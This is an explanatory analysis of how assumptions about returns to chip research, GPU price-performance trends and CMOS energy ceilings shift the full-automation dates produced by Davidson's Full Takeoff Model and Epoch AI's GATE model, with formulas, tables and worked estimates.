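# How assumptions about hardware research returns and physical ceilings change modelled AI automation dates

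## How the two models turn research spending into an automation date

Economists and AI researchers have built simulations that estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) could do nearly all the work people now do. The user enters assumptions about investment, research and computing, and the simulation returns a year. The hardware assumptions include how much chips improve for each dollar of research, how far chips are from physical limits, and how much the world initially spends on chip research. Nobody knows these values very precisely, so it matters how much the year shifts when they change.

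Two models are published in enough detail to trace how research spending leads to an automation date. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) introduced the Full Takeoff Model, which the research group Epoch AI coded. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Epoch AI's own Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In both models, money buys chips and pays for research, and the research makes computing cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Developers can then train larger AI systems, which can do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more chips and research.

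### From dollars to automated tasks

Both models count computing in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The numbers are huge, so the modellers work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 1e36 FLOP is a 1 followed by 36 zeros, which is three orders of magnitude (1,000 times) larger than 1e33. Hardware efficiency, written H, is how much computing a dollar of AI hardware buys. GATE starts H at 1e18 FLOP per year per dollar, roughly what an Nvidia H100 chip delivers per dollar at a price of $40,000.

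Software efficiency, written S, puts algorithms in the same currency. Suppose a new training method gets the same result with a tenth of the computing. Each FLOP now does the work of ten old ones, and S has risen by one order of magnitude. Physical computing multiplied by S is called effective compute. For the largest training run (the process in which an AI system learns from data), Davidson writes it as

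effective compute = S × H × dollars spent on computing

Because the three terms multiply, a tenfold gain in one has the same effect as a tenfold gain in another. If a decade of disappointing chip research leaves H ten times lower than expected, the training run shrinks as much as it would with a budget ten times smaller. In GATE, however, better algorithms improve every chip already in place, while better hardware helps only with chips bought from then on. About 30% of the old stock drops out each year.

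The training requirement is the amount of effective compute that a model assumes is enough to train AI that can do all the tasks in question. Both teams call it highly uncertain, and both rely on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which reasons from the computing done by human brains and by evolution. Davidson's best guess is 1e36 FLOP. GATE's default is 10^36.5, or about 3e36, and its parameter appendix allows values from 1e33 to 1e41. The gap between the two central figures is larger than it looks, because Davidson measures effective compute against the algorithms of 2020 and GATE against those of early 2025. Five years of algorithmic progress therefore count towards Davidson's target but not GATE's.

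AI that falls short of full automation can still earn money and help with research, so the models also need a starting point for partial automation. Davidson sets this at AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The effective FLOP gap is the factor by which effective training compute must then grow to reach full automation. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, where a 1e32 run yields AI that can do 20% of the tasks and a 1e36 run yields AI that can do them all. The evidence is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from how IQ varies with brain size suggests about two. Davidson treats anything from one to eight as plausible.

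GATE turns effective compute into automated tasks with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Below a threshold, extra computing automates nothing new. Above it, each order of magnitude automates the same additional share of tasks, until effective compute reaches the training requirement and the share reaches 100%. Between those two points the share is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [1 − log₁₀(T / C) / Δ]

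where f₀ is the share already automated at the start (10% by default), T is the training requirement, C is the effective compute behind the best system, and Δ is the gap between threshold and requirement in orders of magnitude. Erdil and colleagues set Δ at 55% of the distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025, 5e25 FLOP, to T. That distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude. So Δ comes to about 5.9, automation starts to climb near 10^30.6, and every order of magnitude after that adds about 15 percentage points.

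C also includes a credit for letting a trained system compute for longer on each task. By default, this credit can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. A training run of 1e34 would therefore be enough for AI to do every task, though the hardest ones would be expensive to run.

The automation date is the first year in which a model has AI able to perform all the tasks it covers. Davidson's model covers cognitive tasks, while GATE covers all economically useful labour, including physical work. The takeoff length is the number of years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%. Davidson counts a task as one AI could automate only if automating it would be profitable, firms could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, and the world has enough chips to run the necessary copies of the AI. Neither model's date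 requires firms to have actually automated the tasks.

### Preset spending against a planner

The models differ in what determines investment. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson sets the growth rates of investment in advance, and they switch once, when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. Before that point, research spending grows at about its recent pace. Investors then "wake up" to what AI is worth. The labour and capital in hardware research start to grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour in software research by 25% instead of 20%. World spending on AI computing also doubles about every three years, and the share of the world's AI chips that goes to the largest training run triples each year until it hits a cap.

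These rates are judgement calls. For hardware research, Davidson eyeballed past growth in chip research and in American defence and space research after the Second World War. The model does not represent incentives to invest, and Davidson calls the assumptions "hacky".

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical summary on the model's website, sets out separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function combines capital, human labour and effective compute. At each step of the simulation, the size of the largest training run determines how many tasks AI can do. The production functions then give the year's output and research progress, which determine the next training run.

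AI does some of the research. If it can do half the tasks in chip design, human researchers move to the other half, and the pace of progress at least doubles for a while. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing the effective FLOP gap would take about 12 years with human investment alone, but takes about five with AI doing part of the work.

In GATE, a single imagined decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, divides world output in each simulated year among consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides the available computing between training new systems and running existing ones. It makes these choices to maximize people's long-run well-being from consumption, discounted at 5% a year.

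By default, the planner also has complete foresight. Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation that this includes certainty that every task will eventually be automated. To find the best plan, the program starts with a guess at the whole path of decisions and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction raises the total. The planner doesn't buy all the chips at once because each additional chip costs much more the faster the stock grows.

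Because of this difference, the same change to a hardware assumption can move the two models' dates by different amounts, even when everything else matches. If chip research has low returns, GATE's planner can move money into algorithms or buy more chips, which shortens the delay. It can also spend less on AI overall because AI has become a worse investment, which lengthens the delay. Davidson's growth rates don't depend on research returns, except through the timing of the wake-up and the size of the economy.

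GATE also differs from Davidson's model in how automation feeds back into research. Its research input is money, and it doesn't model human and AI researchers separately. AI speeds up research by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes both models as adding the automation of AI research to the biological anchors method, a description that fits Davidson's model well but GATE only loosely.

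### The dates the models give

Davidson ran the Full Takeoff Model 10,000 times for the 2023 report, drawing each input at random from a range. The median automation date was 2043, and the median takeoff length was 2.9 years. About a tenth of the runs reached full automation before 2030, and at least a tenth had not reached it by 2100. Among the runs that reached it by then, the middle 80% of takeoff lengths ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The model's website gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years, so a difference of a year or two should carry little weight.

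*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's launch announcement, emphasised the path to automation more than a date. It reported that even with modest returns to research, the simulated world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045. The default run is far more abrupt than that horizon suggests, because the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year.

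*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives a figure of $25 trillion for 2025 and default economic growth of 23% in 2027. It also reports that growth can pass 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, which suggests that the default run has automated roughly 30% of tasks by 2027, two years after it begins.

Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, call the 2027 growth figure "extremely unlikely" to prove correct. In the documentation, Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as "conditional forecasts" that depend on the chosen assumptions, says they are not its own forecasts, and rates the numbers as much less reliable than the qualitative patterns. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration against real-world data as work still to do. The model's planner is part of the problem. In a review of GATE, the economist Ben Golub notes that the paper does not present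 the planner's choices as a stand-in for what markets would do.

Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report and has since changed its name, now heads it with a general notice that some content may be outdated. The notice includes no new dates. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an outside re-run of Davidson's model with more recent evidence, predicts full automation by about 2030.

The differences between runs are therefore more useful for studying hardware assumptions than the dates themselves. A model can be wrong about the date by years and still show which assumptions move it, but only if the error in the date doesn't also distort those differences. This is a real concern with GATE because its modelled spending is so far from reality.

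### From orders of magnitude to years

Hardware assumptions come in awkward units, such as exponents, dollars and FLOP per dollar. A rule of thumb puts them on a common scale. Davidson's shorthand for takeoff is distance divided by speed, and the same idea works for shifts in the automation date:

shift in years ≈ orders of magnitude gained or lost ÷ yearly growth of effective compute, in orders of magnitude

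Suppose effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or a little more than threefold. An assumption that makes H ten times lower then delays automation by about two years, while one that halves H, a drop of 0.3 of an order of magnitude, delays it by about seven months.

By Davidson's own numbers, human investment alone raises the effective compute of the largest run by an average of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year over a gap of four orders of magnitude. The rate is about 0.7 after the wake-up and falls to about 0.4 once that run's share of the world's chips can no longer grow.

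Davidson's published dates for three training requirements provide a check. The table compares them with the dates from biological anchors, whose target, "transformative AI", is somewhat less demanding than Davidson's.

| Training requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
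| 1e39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

In the Full Takeoff Model, each increase of three orders of magnitude in the compute requirement delays automation by six years, or two years per order of magnitude. The requirement's own effect is somewhat larger, because the effective FLOP gap also widens as the requirement rises. For a given requirement, a wider gap brings automation forward because partly capable AI arrives sooner and starts to help. If Davidson had held the gap at four throughout, the date would be earlier than 2038 for a requirement of 1e33 FLOP and later than 2050 for 1e39 FLOP.

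A second comparison gives a similar figure. Davidson repeated the 10,000 runs with a median training requirement of about 1e31 instead of 1e36, and the median date moved from 2043.3 to 2033.7, or 1.9 years earlier per order of magnitude.

How long it takes to gain an order of magnitude of effective compute depends on the growth rate, which is disputed. In the re-run that gave 2030, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year (1.1 orders of magnitude), against about 2.5-fold (0.4 orders of magnitude) in the original model. An order of magnitude therefore takes about eleven months at the faster rate and two and a half years at the slower one. If the faster rate is closer to the truth, every hardware effect quoted in years in this debate shrinks by more than half.

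The yardstick also ignores the feedback from automation, and near the end of the process that is a serious omission. Davidson's simulations show how serious. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time is 3.1 years for H and 2.9 years for S. Together that makes about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, before any growth in spending. One year before full automation the doubling times are 0.3 and 0.2 years, which together come to about 2.5 orders of magnitude a year. (The sums are rough, since Davidson took each median separately.)

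Losing an order of magnitude early therefore delays automation by years and also postpones when AI begins to speed up research. The same loss in the final year delays automation by a few months. In Biological anchors, which has no such feedback and lets training spending grow more slowly, raising the target from 1e36 to 1e39 delays automation by four years per order of magnitude, twice as much as in the Full Takeoff Model.

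## Returns to hardware research

In GATE, a single equation determines how fast chips improve. With H for hardware efficiency and I for the world's yearly spending on hardware research, it is

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

The economist Charles Jones used an equation of this kind in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity, and others have since applied it to particular technologies. *GATE* uses one version for hardware and another for software, each with its own parameter values.

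The spending exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly growth responds to research spending in the same year. At λ = 1, doubling the budget doubles the growth rate. At GATE's default of 0.14, doubling the budget raises the growth rate by a tenth, for example from 27.5% to 30.3% a year, and a tenfold budget raises it by 38%. Economists call this weak response "stepping on toes", because researchers working on the same problems at the same time get in each other's way. GATE allows values from 0.0625 to 1. At the lowest value, doubling the budget raises the growth rate by 4%.

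The difficulty exponent φ (phi) sets how much harder progress becomes as chips improve. Economists call this effect "fishing out" because researchers catch the easy ideas first. At the default of 0.0769, each doubling of H cuts the growth rate by about 5%, so 27.5% a year becomes 26.1%. The range for φ is also wide. A doubling of H cuts the growth rate by less than 1% at φ = 0.01 and by half at φ = 1.

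The remaining parameter, θ (theta), is a scaling constant with no independent evidence for its value. Epoch AI sets it to 0.192 so that H grows at 27.5% a year at the start of 2025, when the world spends $100 billion a year on hardware research. This is a continuous rate, so it compounds to about 32% over a full year. At that rate, H doubles every two and a half years and gains about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. GATE also multiplies the growth rate by a factor that shrinks as H nears a physical ceiling, but the calculations below omit this factor.

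H and I are so large that a small change in either exponent greatly changes the right-hand side of the equation. A test that changes an exponent but not θ therefore mostly measures an accidental jump in the starting growth rate. The comparisons below reset θ so that every case starts from 27.5% growth. With φ = 1 and everything else at its default, this requires a θ of about 8e15, although GATE's stated range for θ stops at 1,000.

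### Where the exponents come from

The evidence behind φ comes from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, which measures returns differently, as the number of times FLOP per dollar doubles for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Davidson calculates this by dividing the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative spending. Cumulative spending is the total the industry has invested in semiconductor research up to that point, in inflation-adjusted dollars. The result depends on the period. The last row covers graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training.

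| Period | Growth of cumulative research spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Doublings per doubling of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

Davidson takes the GPU figure, 5.2, as the best guess for today. At that value, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes only about 14% more research than the one before. GATE quotes the same 5.2 with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. Those limits are the lowest and highest values in the table, and both come from other periods and from computing hardware more broadly, so the range isn't a margin of error on the GPU figure.

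The least certain part of the estimate is whose research to count. The GPU row divides progress in one kind of chip by growth in the whole semiconductor industry's research spending. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, raised its own research spending by about 14% a year between 2005 and 2021, according to figures Davidson collected for another purpose. Dividing 28% by 14% gives returns of 2 instead of 5.2. That calculation leaves out too much, because Nvidia's chips also depend on better factories. The research budget of TSMC, which makes advanced chips for other companies, grew by only 4–5% a year. Davidson suggests that the narrow measure matters more over short periods, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing to AI, and the broad measure matters more over long periods, when progress needs new kinds of computing.

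Epoch AI based its estimate of λ on software research, not on measurements of how chip research responds to a bigger budget. *GATE* anchors the estimate "weakly" on a 2024 analysis by Erdil and colleagues of Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of the work that went into it. That analysis put λ at about 0.4, with research measured in human labour. GATE's input is money, and extra money doesn't buy proportionally more labour, so Epoch AI multiplied 0.4 by 0.35 to get 0.14. It calculated the limits of the range the same way, multiplying 0.25 by 0.25 to get 0.0625 and 1 by 1 to get 1.

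Epoch AI then combined the two sources. Dividing 0.4 by 5.2 gives φ = 0.0769.

### Two different numbers called "returns"

Dividing λ by φ gives the research return ratio, the long-run number of doublings of H per doubling of research input. With the labour figure for λ, GATE's ratio is 0.4 / 0.0769, or 5.2, the same as in Davidson. But GATE's equation uses the money figure, which gives 0.14 / 0.0769, or about 1.8. A sustained doubling of dollars therefore eventually produces about five doublings of H in Davidson's model and fewer than two in GATE, even though both are based on "returns of 5.2".

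The conversion looks like a mistake. Davidson measured research in dollars, so 5.2 was already a return on money, but Epoch AI treated it as a return on labour and then applied the discount for turning money into labour. To keep a money ratio of 5.2 with λ at 0.14, φ would have to be about 0.027. There is still a case for the lower ratio. If every government and chip company tried to expand research at once, much of the new money would go into higher salaries for the same engineers, which happened less during the slow growth that Davidson's data cover. *GATE* mentions lowering λ to represent human bottlenecks, but it doesn't offer this as the reason for the mismatch.

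Davidson's Full Takeoff Model also allows for researchers getting in each other's way, using an exponent called the parallelisation penalty, which plays the same role as λ. The model raises each year's research input to this power before adding it to the cumulative total, so, despite the name, a lower number means a harsher penalty. As Davidson notes in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, historical data determine only the product of the penalty and the returns. If the penalty is 0.7, returns per unit of adjusted input have to rise from 5.2 to about 7.4 to fit the same history.

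In the long run, the penalty does not change what steadily growing budgets achieve, but a harsher penalty lengthens the delay before faster spending improves chips. Even without a penalty, the response in Davidson's model is slow because the growth rate of cumulative spending changes gradually. When annual spending growth switches from 5% to 17%, Davidson finds that cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% growth. FLOP per dollar would grow at 88% a year, doubling every nine months, only once cumulative spending is growing at 17%.

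In *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a commenter reported that lowering the parallelization setting in the model's online version from its preset of 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years with Davidson's best-guess values and by two years with the aggressive ones. Only part of this delay comes from hardware research, because the same penalty applies to software research.

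The two models are mathematically closer than their numbers suggest. Added up over time, GATE's equation becomes Davidson's rule, with each doubling of cumulative adjusted spending producing 1/φ doublings of H. The main difference is the penalty λ, which is 0.7 in Davidson's model and 0.14 in GATE. Suppose annual research spending grows at 17% a year for ten years, after growing at 5%. By hand calculation, Davidson's rule (with a penalty of 0.7 and returns of 7.4) raises H by about 1.7 orders of magnitude, and GATE's default equation raises it by about 1.2. At half an order of magnitude a year, that gap equals eleven months.

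### Why the long-run ratio hardly shows within twenty years

The research return ratio describes where growth ends up. If spending rises at a steady rate, the growth of H drifts towards a level at which rising difficulty exactly cancels rising budgets, and that level is

long-run growth of H = (λ / φ) × growth of research spending

By this formula, GATE's defaults don't fit together well. If research spending grew at 5.4% a year, as cumulative spending did in Davidson's GPU data, H would eventually grow at about 10% a year, but the model starts with H growing at 27.5% a year.

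Growth in H falls very slowly towards its long-run rate. With φ at 0.0769, H has to double many times before difficulty builds up. After 20 years of 5.4% spending growth, H has gained 2.1 orders of magnitude and is still growing at 22% a year. Setting φ to 0.027, which restores the ratio of 5.2, raises the gain to 2.4 orders of magnitude. Nearly tripling the long-run returns to hardware research, from 1.8 to 5.2, therefore brings automation forward by about six months, though the difference would be years if growth fell quickly.

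The product of the spending exponent λ and spending growth sets how fast the growth rate approaches its long-run level. With spending growing at 17%, the remaining gap takes about 29 years to halve at λ = 0.14 and four years at λ = 1. A low λ therefore weakens the response to spending and also delays the point at which the long-run ratio becomes relevant.

The next table covers the extremes of GATE's ranges over ten years. The figures are hand calculations from the growth equation with no ceiling, not results from running GATE. Research spending stays constant in the first three rows. In the last three, it jumps tenfold at the start and stays there. The final column compares each row with the default exponents under the same spending, at half an order of magnitude of effective compute per year.

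| Research spending | λ | φ | Gain in H over ten years (orders of magnitude) | Difference from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.14 | 0.01 | 1.18 | 2 months gained |
| Constant | 0.14 | 0.0769 | 1.08 | – |
| Constant | 0.14 | 1 | 0.57 | 1 year lost |
| Tenfold jump | 0.0625 | 0.0769 | 1.2 | 5 months lost |
| Tenfold jump | 0.14 | 0.0769 | 1.4 | – |
| Tenfold jump | 1 | 0.0769 | 6.4 | 10 years gained |

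The constant-spending rows come from a short formula. When I doesn't change, the equation solves to

H after t years = starting H × (1 + 0.275 × φ × t)^(1/φ)

With the default φ and t = 10, the bracket is 1.211. Raising it to the power of 13 gives a twelvefold gain, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. For the tenfold jump, 0.275 becomes 0.275 × 10^λ.

Varying φ from 0.01 to 1 changes the ten-year gain by 0.6 orders of magnitude, and nearly all of that change comes from the pessimistic end. Lowering φ from the default to 0.01 raises the long-run ratio from 1.8 to 14 but gains only two months. Raising it to 1 has a larger effect, because growth falls from 27.5% to about 7% within the decade. But such a steep slope is hard to reconcile with history. With λ at 0.14, it implies that doubling research spending eventually raises H by a tenth, while all four of Davidson's periods show at least four doublings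 of H for the same increase in spending.

The effect of the spending exponent, λ, depends on how much spending grows. If spending stays constant, λ has no effect, because θ already accounts for the starting budget. If spending grows at 5% a year, the full range of λ gives 1.1 to 1.4 orders of magnitude over ten years, a difference of about six months. After a tenfold jump in spending, it gives 1.2 to 6.4 orders of magnitude.

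The ten-year gain in the last row of the table means that, over a ten-year period, better chips alone would add as much effective compute as a normal decade of progress in chips, algorithms and spending combined. It can't be a shift in a date, because the period is only ten years long. H would rise a thousandfold in a little over three years and pass GATE's default ceiling in under seven, so in the model itself the ceiling would limit the gain. If effective compute instead grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, the year lost at φ = 1 shrinks to less than six months and the ten-year gain to four and a half years.

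Two pairs of exponents with the same long-run ratio show that λ matters most. λ = 0.14 with φ = 0.027 and λ = 0.4 with φ = 0.0769 both give a ratio of 5.2. Either pair would repair the mismatch in GATE's calibration, and at 5.4% spending growth they give identical results over 20 years. After a tenfold jump in spending, however, the first pair raises H by 1.6 orders of magnitude in ten years and the second by 2.4. This difference amounts to about 20 months, even though the two pairs have the same "returns to research".

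λ matters more than any other part of the hardware equation only if research budgets surge. GATE's planner can choose such a surge. λ has less effect under Davidson's smoother growth rates, at least in the first decade, though the *Takeoff speeds report* says a one-time jump in budgets is plausible and would shorten the delay.

### How fast AI chips have actually improved

The starting growth rate is the part of the equation that can be checked most directly against data. GATE's 27.5% implies a doubling time of 2.52 years, which is very close to the long-run trend for GPUs. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which supplied the GPU data for Davidson's 5.2, found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning.

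A newer series from Epoch AI covers the chips that AI developers bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. In the fitted trend, performance per dollar grows 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. GATE's assumption is equivalent to 32% a year, which is below this interval.

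Three years is a short window, and growth within it was uneven. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. But a longer comparison also gives 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch nine years earlier, in 2016.

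The series reflects prices as well as technology. Nvidia charges a high margin, so performance per dollar can change with its pricing power even if the chips stay the same. Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, which raises the chips' measured performance per dollar. It also uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads don't reach. Davidson avoids part of the pricing problem by treating FLOP per dollar as performance per chip and ignoring any rise in chip prices when demand surges. This simplifies the model, but market data then don't test the assumption cleanly.

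Number precision also complicates the comparison. Storing numbers in fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise, and AI training can use less precise numbers than most scientific computing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes speed for AI and precision for science as conflicting demands that Nvidia has to balance in each design. A FLOP in 2025 may therefore be less precise than a FLOP in 2015, and every growth rate depends on how the analyst accounts for precision.

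One approach is to measure every chip in the same number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, which are precise to about seven decimal digits. This keeps old and new chips comparable but misses the gains from faster formats on newer chips. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed per chip, before adjusting for price, rose by 36% a year in 16-bit operations and at a similar rate in 32-bit ones. Number formats designed for machine learning, and circuits called tensor cores, added further gains, so a fixed format understates what AI developers gained.

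The newer Epoch AI series instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each. A chip that runs 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed scores the same in both formats, so the move to shorter numbers doesn't inflate the 49%. Developers who make that move still get more operations for their money. If halving the bits doubles the speed, they gain 0.3 orders of magnitude, worth about seven months on the yardstick used above. But they can do this only a few times, since going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings and leaves little room for more. A forecaster who counts raw operations in the fastest format would see growth above 49% while the switch lasts, but would be wrong to extend that rate for decades.

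If GATE started at the newly measured rate, with its other defaults unchanged and constant research spending, H would gain about 1.5 orders of magnitude in ten years instead of 1.1. That would bring automation forward by about ten months, more than tripling the long-run return ratio would. It is fairly clear that GATE's default starting rate is too low, because the model applies a trend for GPUs in general to chips that companies now design for AI.

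The 49% doesn't yet show that the AI boom has sped up chip progress, so it isn't yet evidence on λ. The old doubling time for machine-learning GPUs, 2.07 years, lies inside the new interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years, so AI chips may have continued on their earlier path. Estimating λ would also require knowing how much research on AI chips has grown and how long the results take to reach products. Davidson had only a guess for the first of these, "maybe a few billion" dollars a year.

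## Physical ceilings on chips and on total computing

The growth equation would let chips improve forever, so GATE adds a maximum. By default, H cannot exceed 1e23 FLOP per year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above its starting value of 1e18. Users can set this hardware ceiling anywhere from 1e21 to 1e25, which is three to seven orders of magnitude above the starting value. Moving the ceiling across that whole range shifts an automation date that falls within the next twenty years by less than a year, unless hardware research becomes much faster than it is now.

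### How electricity sets the ceiling

Every operation on a chip turns some energy into heat, so computing costs money however cheap chips become. Epoch AI therefore calculated how much computing a dollar could buy if electricity were the only cost. The calculation in *GATE* assumes chips reach 5e15 FLOP per joule and electricity falls from $0.10 to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour. At the lower price, a dollar buys 3.6e8 joules.

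5e15 FLOP per joule × 3.6e8 joules per dollar ≈ 1.8e24 FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI rounds this down to 1e24 and spreads it over ten years of use, which gives 1e23 FLOP per year per dollar. At that ceiling, the computing power of a $40,000 H100 would cost about 30 cents, including ten years of electricity.

The efficiency figure comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) is the technology behind nearly all current processors. The three researchers added the energy that transistors use when they switch to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

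energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the charge a wire takes up per volt. For each quantity, the paper uses a range of values that future chips might reach. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch at a time, so the lowest count is 30 switches per FLOP. The highest is 3,000, which leaves room for control circuits. The energy per switch ranges from 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules, based on the minimum energy released by erasing a bit (Landauer's principle) plus a margin for reliability. Voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. The paper omits the current that leaks through idle transistors because its estimated effect was negligible.

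With every quantity in the middle of its range, switching and wiring each use about 5e-17 joules per FLOP, which gives roughly 1e16 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew the values at random many times and got a geometric mean of 4.7e15 FLOP per joule. Their figure is lower because whichever of the two parts uses more energy dominates the total in each draw. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

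GATE's range for the ceiling extends by a factor of 100 in each direction, because the electricity price and the ten-year period are also guesses. Epoch AI adds that some other bottleneck might stop progress before it reaches the ceiling.

### Four-bit limits and sixteen-bit chips

GATE bases its starting value on the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 1e15 operations per second, but bases its ceiling on the energy limit for 4-bit arithmetic. Arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy grows with the square of the number of bits, because a simple multiplier for numbers four times as long needs about sixteen times as many logic gates. Their limit for 16-bit arithmetic is therefore about 3e14 FLOP per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

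*GATE* quotes the 16-bit limit just before calculating the ceiling with the 4-bit limit. Using the 16-bit limit of 3e14 in the same formula lowers the ceiling to 1e22 and the headroom from five orders of magnitude to four. The table breaks down the increase from an H100 to each ceiling.

| Change needed to reach the ceiling | 4-bit limit (orders of magnitude) | 16-bit limit (orders of magnitude) |
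|---|---|---|
| Chips become so cheap that only electricity costs anything | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Electricity falls from $0.10 to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chips reach the CMOS energy limit | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 4.0 |

The 4-bit total is above five because GATE rounds its ceiling down. Cheaper electricity accounts for one order of magnitude of the increase. GATE's equation attributes the entire increase to spending on hardware research, even though chip research doesn't make electricity cheaper. If electricity stayed at $0.10, the 16-bit ceiling would be 1e21, the bottom of GATE's range.

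The 4-bit figure has some support, since Ho and colleagues note that AI training can use as few as 8 or even 4 bits. If 4-bit arithmetic trained equally good systems, switching to it would be a real gain, but, like other gains from shorter numbers, it would soon run out. The factor of sixteen is also uncertain. Moving a number along a wire takes energy roughly in proportion to its length in bits, so for a chip that uses most of its energy on wires, the factor would be closer to four. The mismatch would then be 0.6 orders of magnitude instead of 1.2.

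The ten-year period, by contrast, makes the ceiling too low. GATE's 30% yearly loss of chips implies an average life of just over three years. Spreading the same dollar of electricity over three years instead of ten triples the computing per year and raises the ceiling by half an order of magnitude. With that change and the 16-bit limit, the headroom is about 4.5 orders of magnitude. Neither correction changes the date much, because of how GATE applies the ceiling.

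### A gradual slowdown

GATE multiplies the growth rate from research by a damping factor:

damping factor = log(Hmax / H) / log(Hmax / H₀)

Here Hmax is the ceiling and H₀ is the starting value. The factor is the share of headroom left, measured in orders of magnitude. It starts at 1, so the initial growth rate is the same for every ceiling. With five orders of magnitude of headroom, the factor falls to 0.8 once H has grown tenfold, and growth slows from 27.5% a year to 22%. Once H has grown 10,000-fold, the factor is 0.2 and growth is 5.5%. Progress therefore slows a little from the first year, and H approaches the ceiling without reaching it.

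The size of the effect is easiest to see in a simple case, where research alone would keep H growing at 27.5% a year and improvements don't get harder to find (φ = 0). That growth rate is 0.119 orders of magnitude a year. With D for the headroom, the equation solves to

orders of magnitude gained after t years = D × (1 − e^(−0.119 × t / D))

The results in the table are hand calculations, not runs of GATE. The last column converts the twenty-year differences into time, at a rate of half an order of magnitude of effective compute per year.

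| Headroom (orders of magnitude) | Ceiling (FLOP per year per dollar) | Gain in H after 10 years | Gain in H after 20 years | Effect on a date 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1e21 | 0.99 | 1.65 | 6 months later |
| 4 | 1e22 | 1.03 | 1.80 | 2 months later |
| 5 (default) | 1e23 | 1.06 | 1.90 | – |
| 7 | 1e25 | 1.10 | 2.02 | 3 months earlier |
| No ceiling | – | 1.19 | 2.39 | 12 months earlier |

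For a date ten years away, switching between the lowest and highest ceilings makes a difference of 0.11 orders of magnitude, or less than three months. For a date twenty years away, the difference is nine months. Correcting the precision mismatch adds a delay of about one month over ten years and two months over twenty.

The effect is so small because H uses up little of its headroom in this time. At 27.5% a year, H would take 29 years to use up half of the default headroom. The factor also depends on the logarithm of the distance to the ceiling, so a ceiling 10,000 times higher only increases the headroom from three orders of magnitude to seven.

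The ceiling matters slightly less when hardware research gets harder over time, because slower progress leaves H further from every ceiling. At GATE's default φ, the ten-year gains are 0.92, 0.98 and 1.01 for headrooms of three, five and seven.

### What could stop chips sooner

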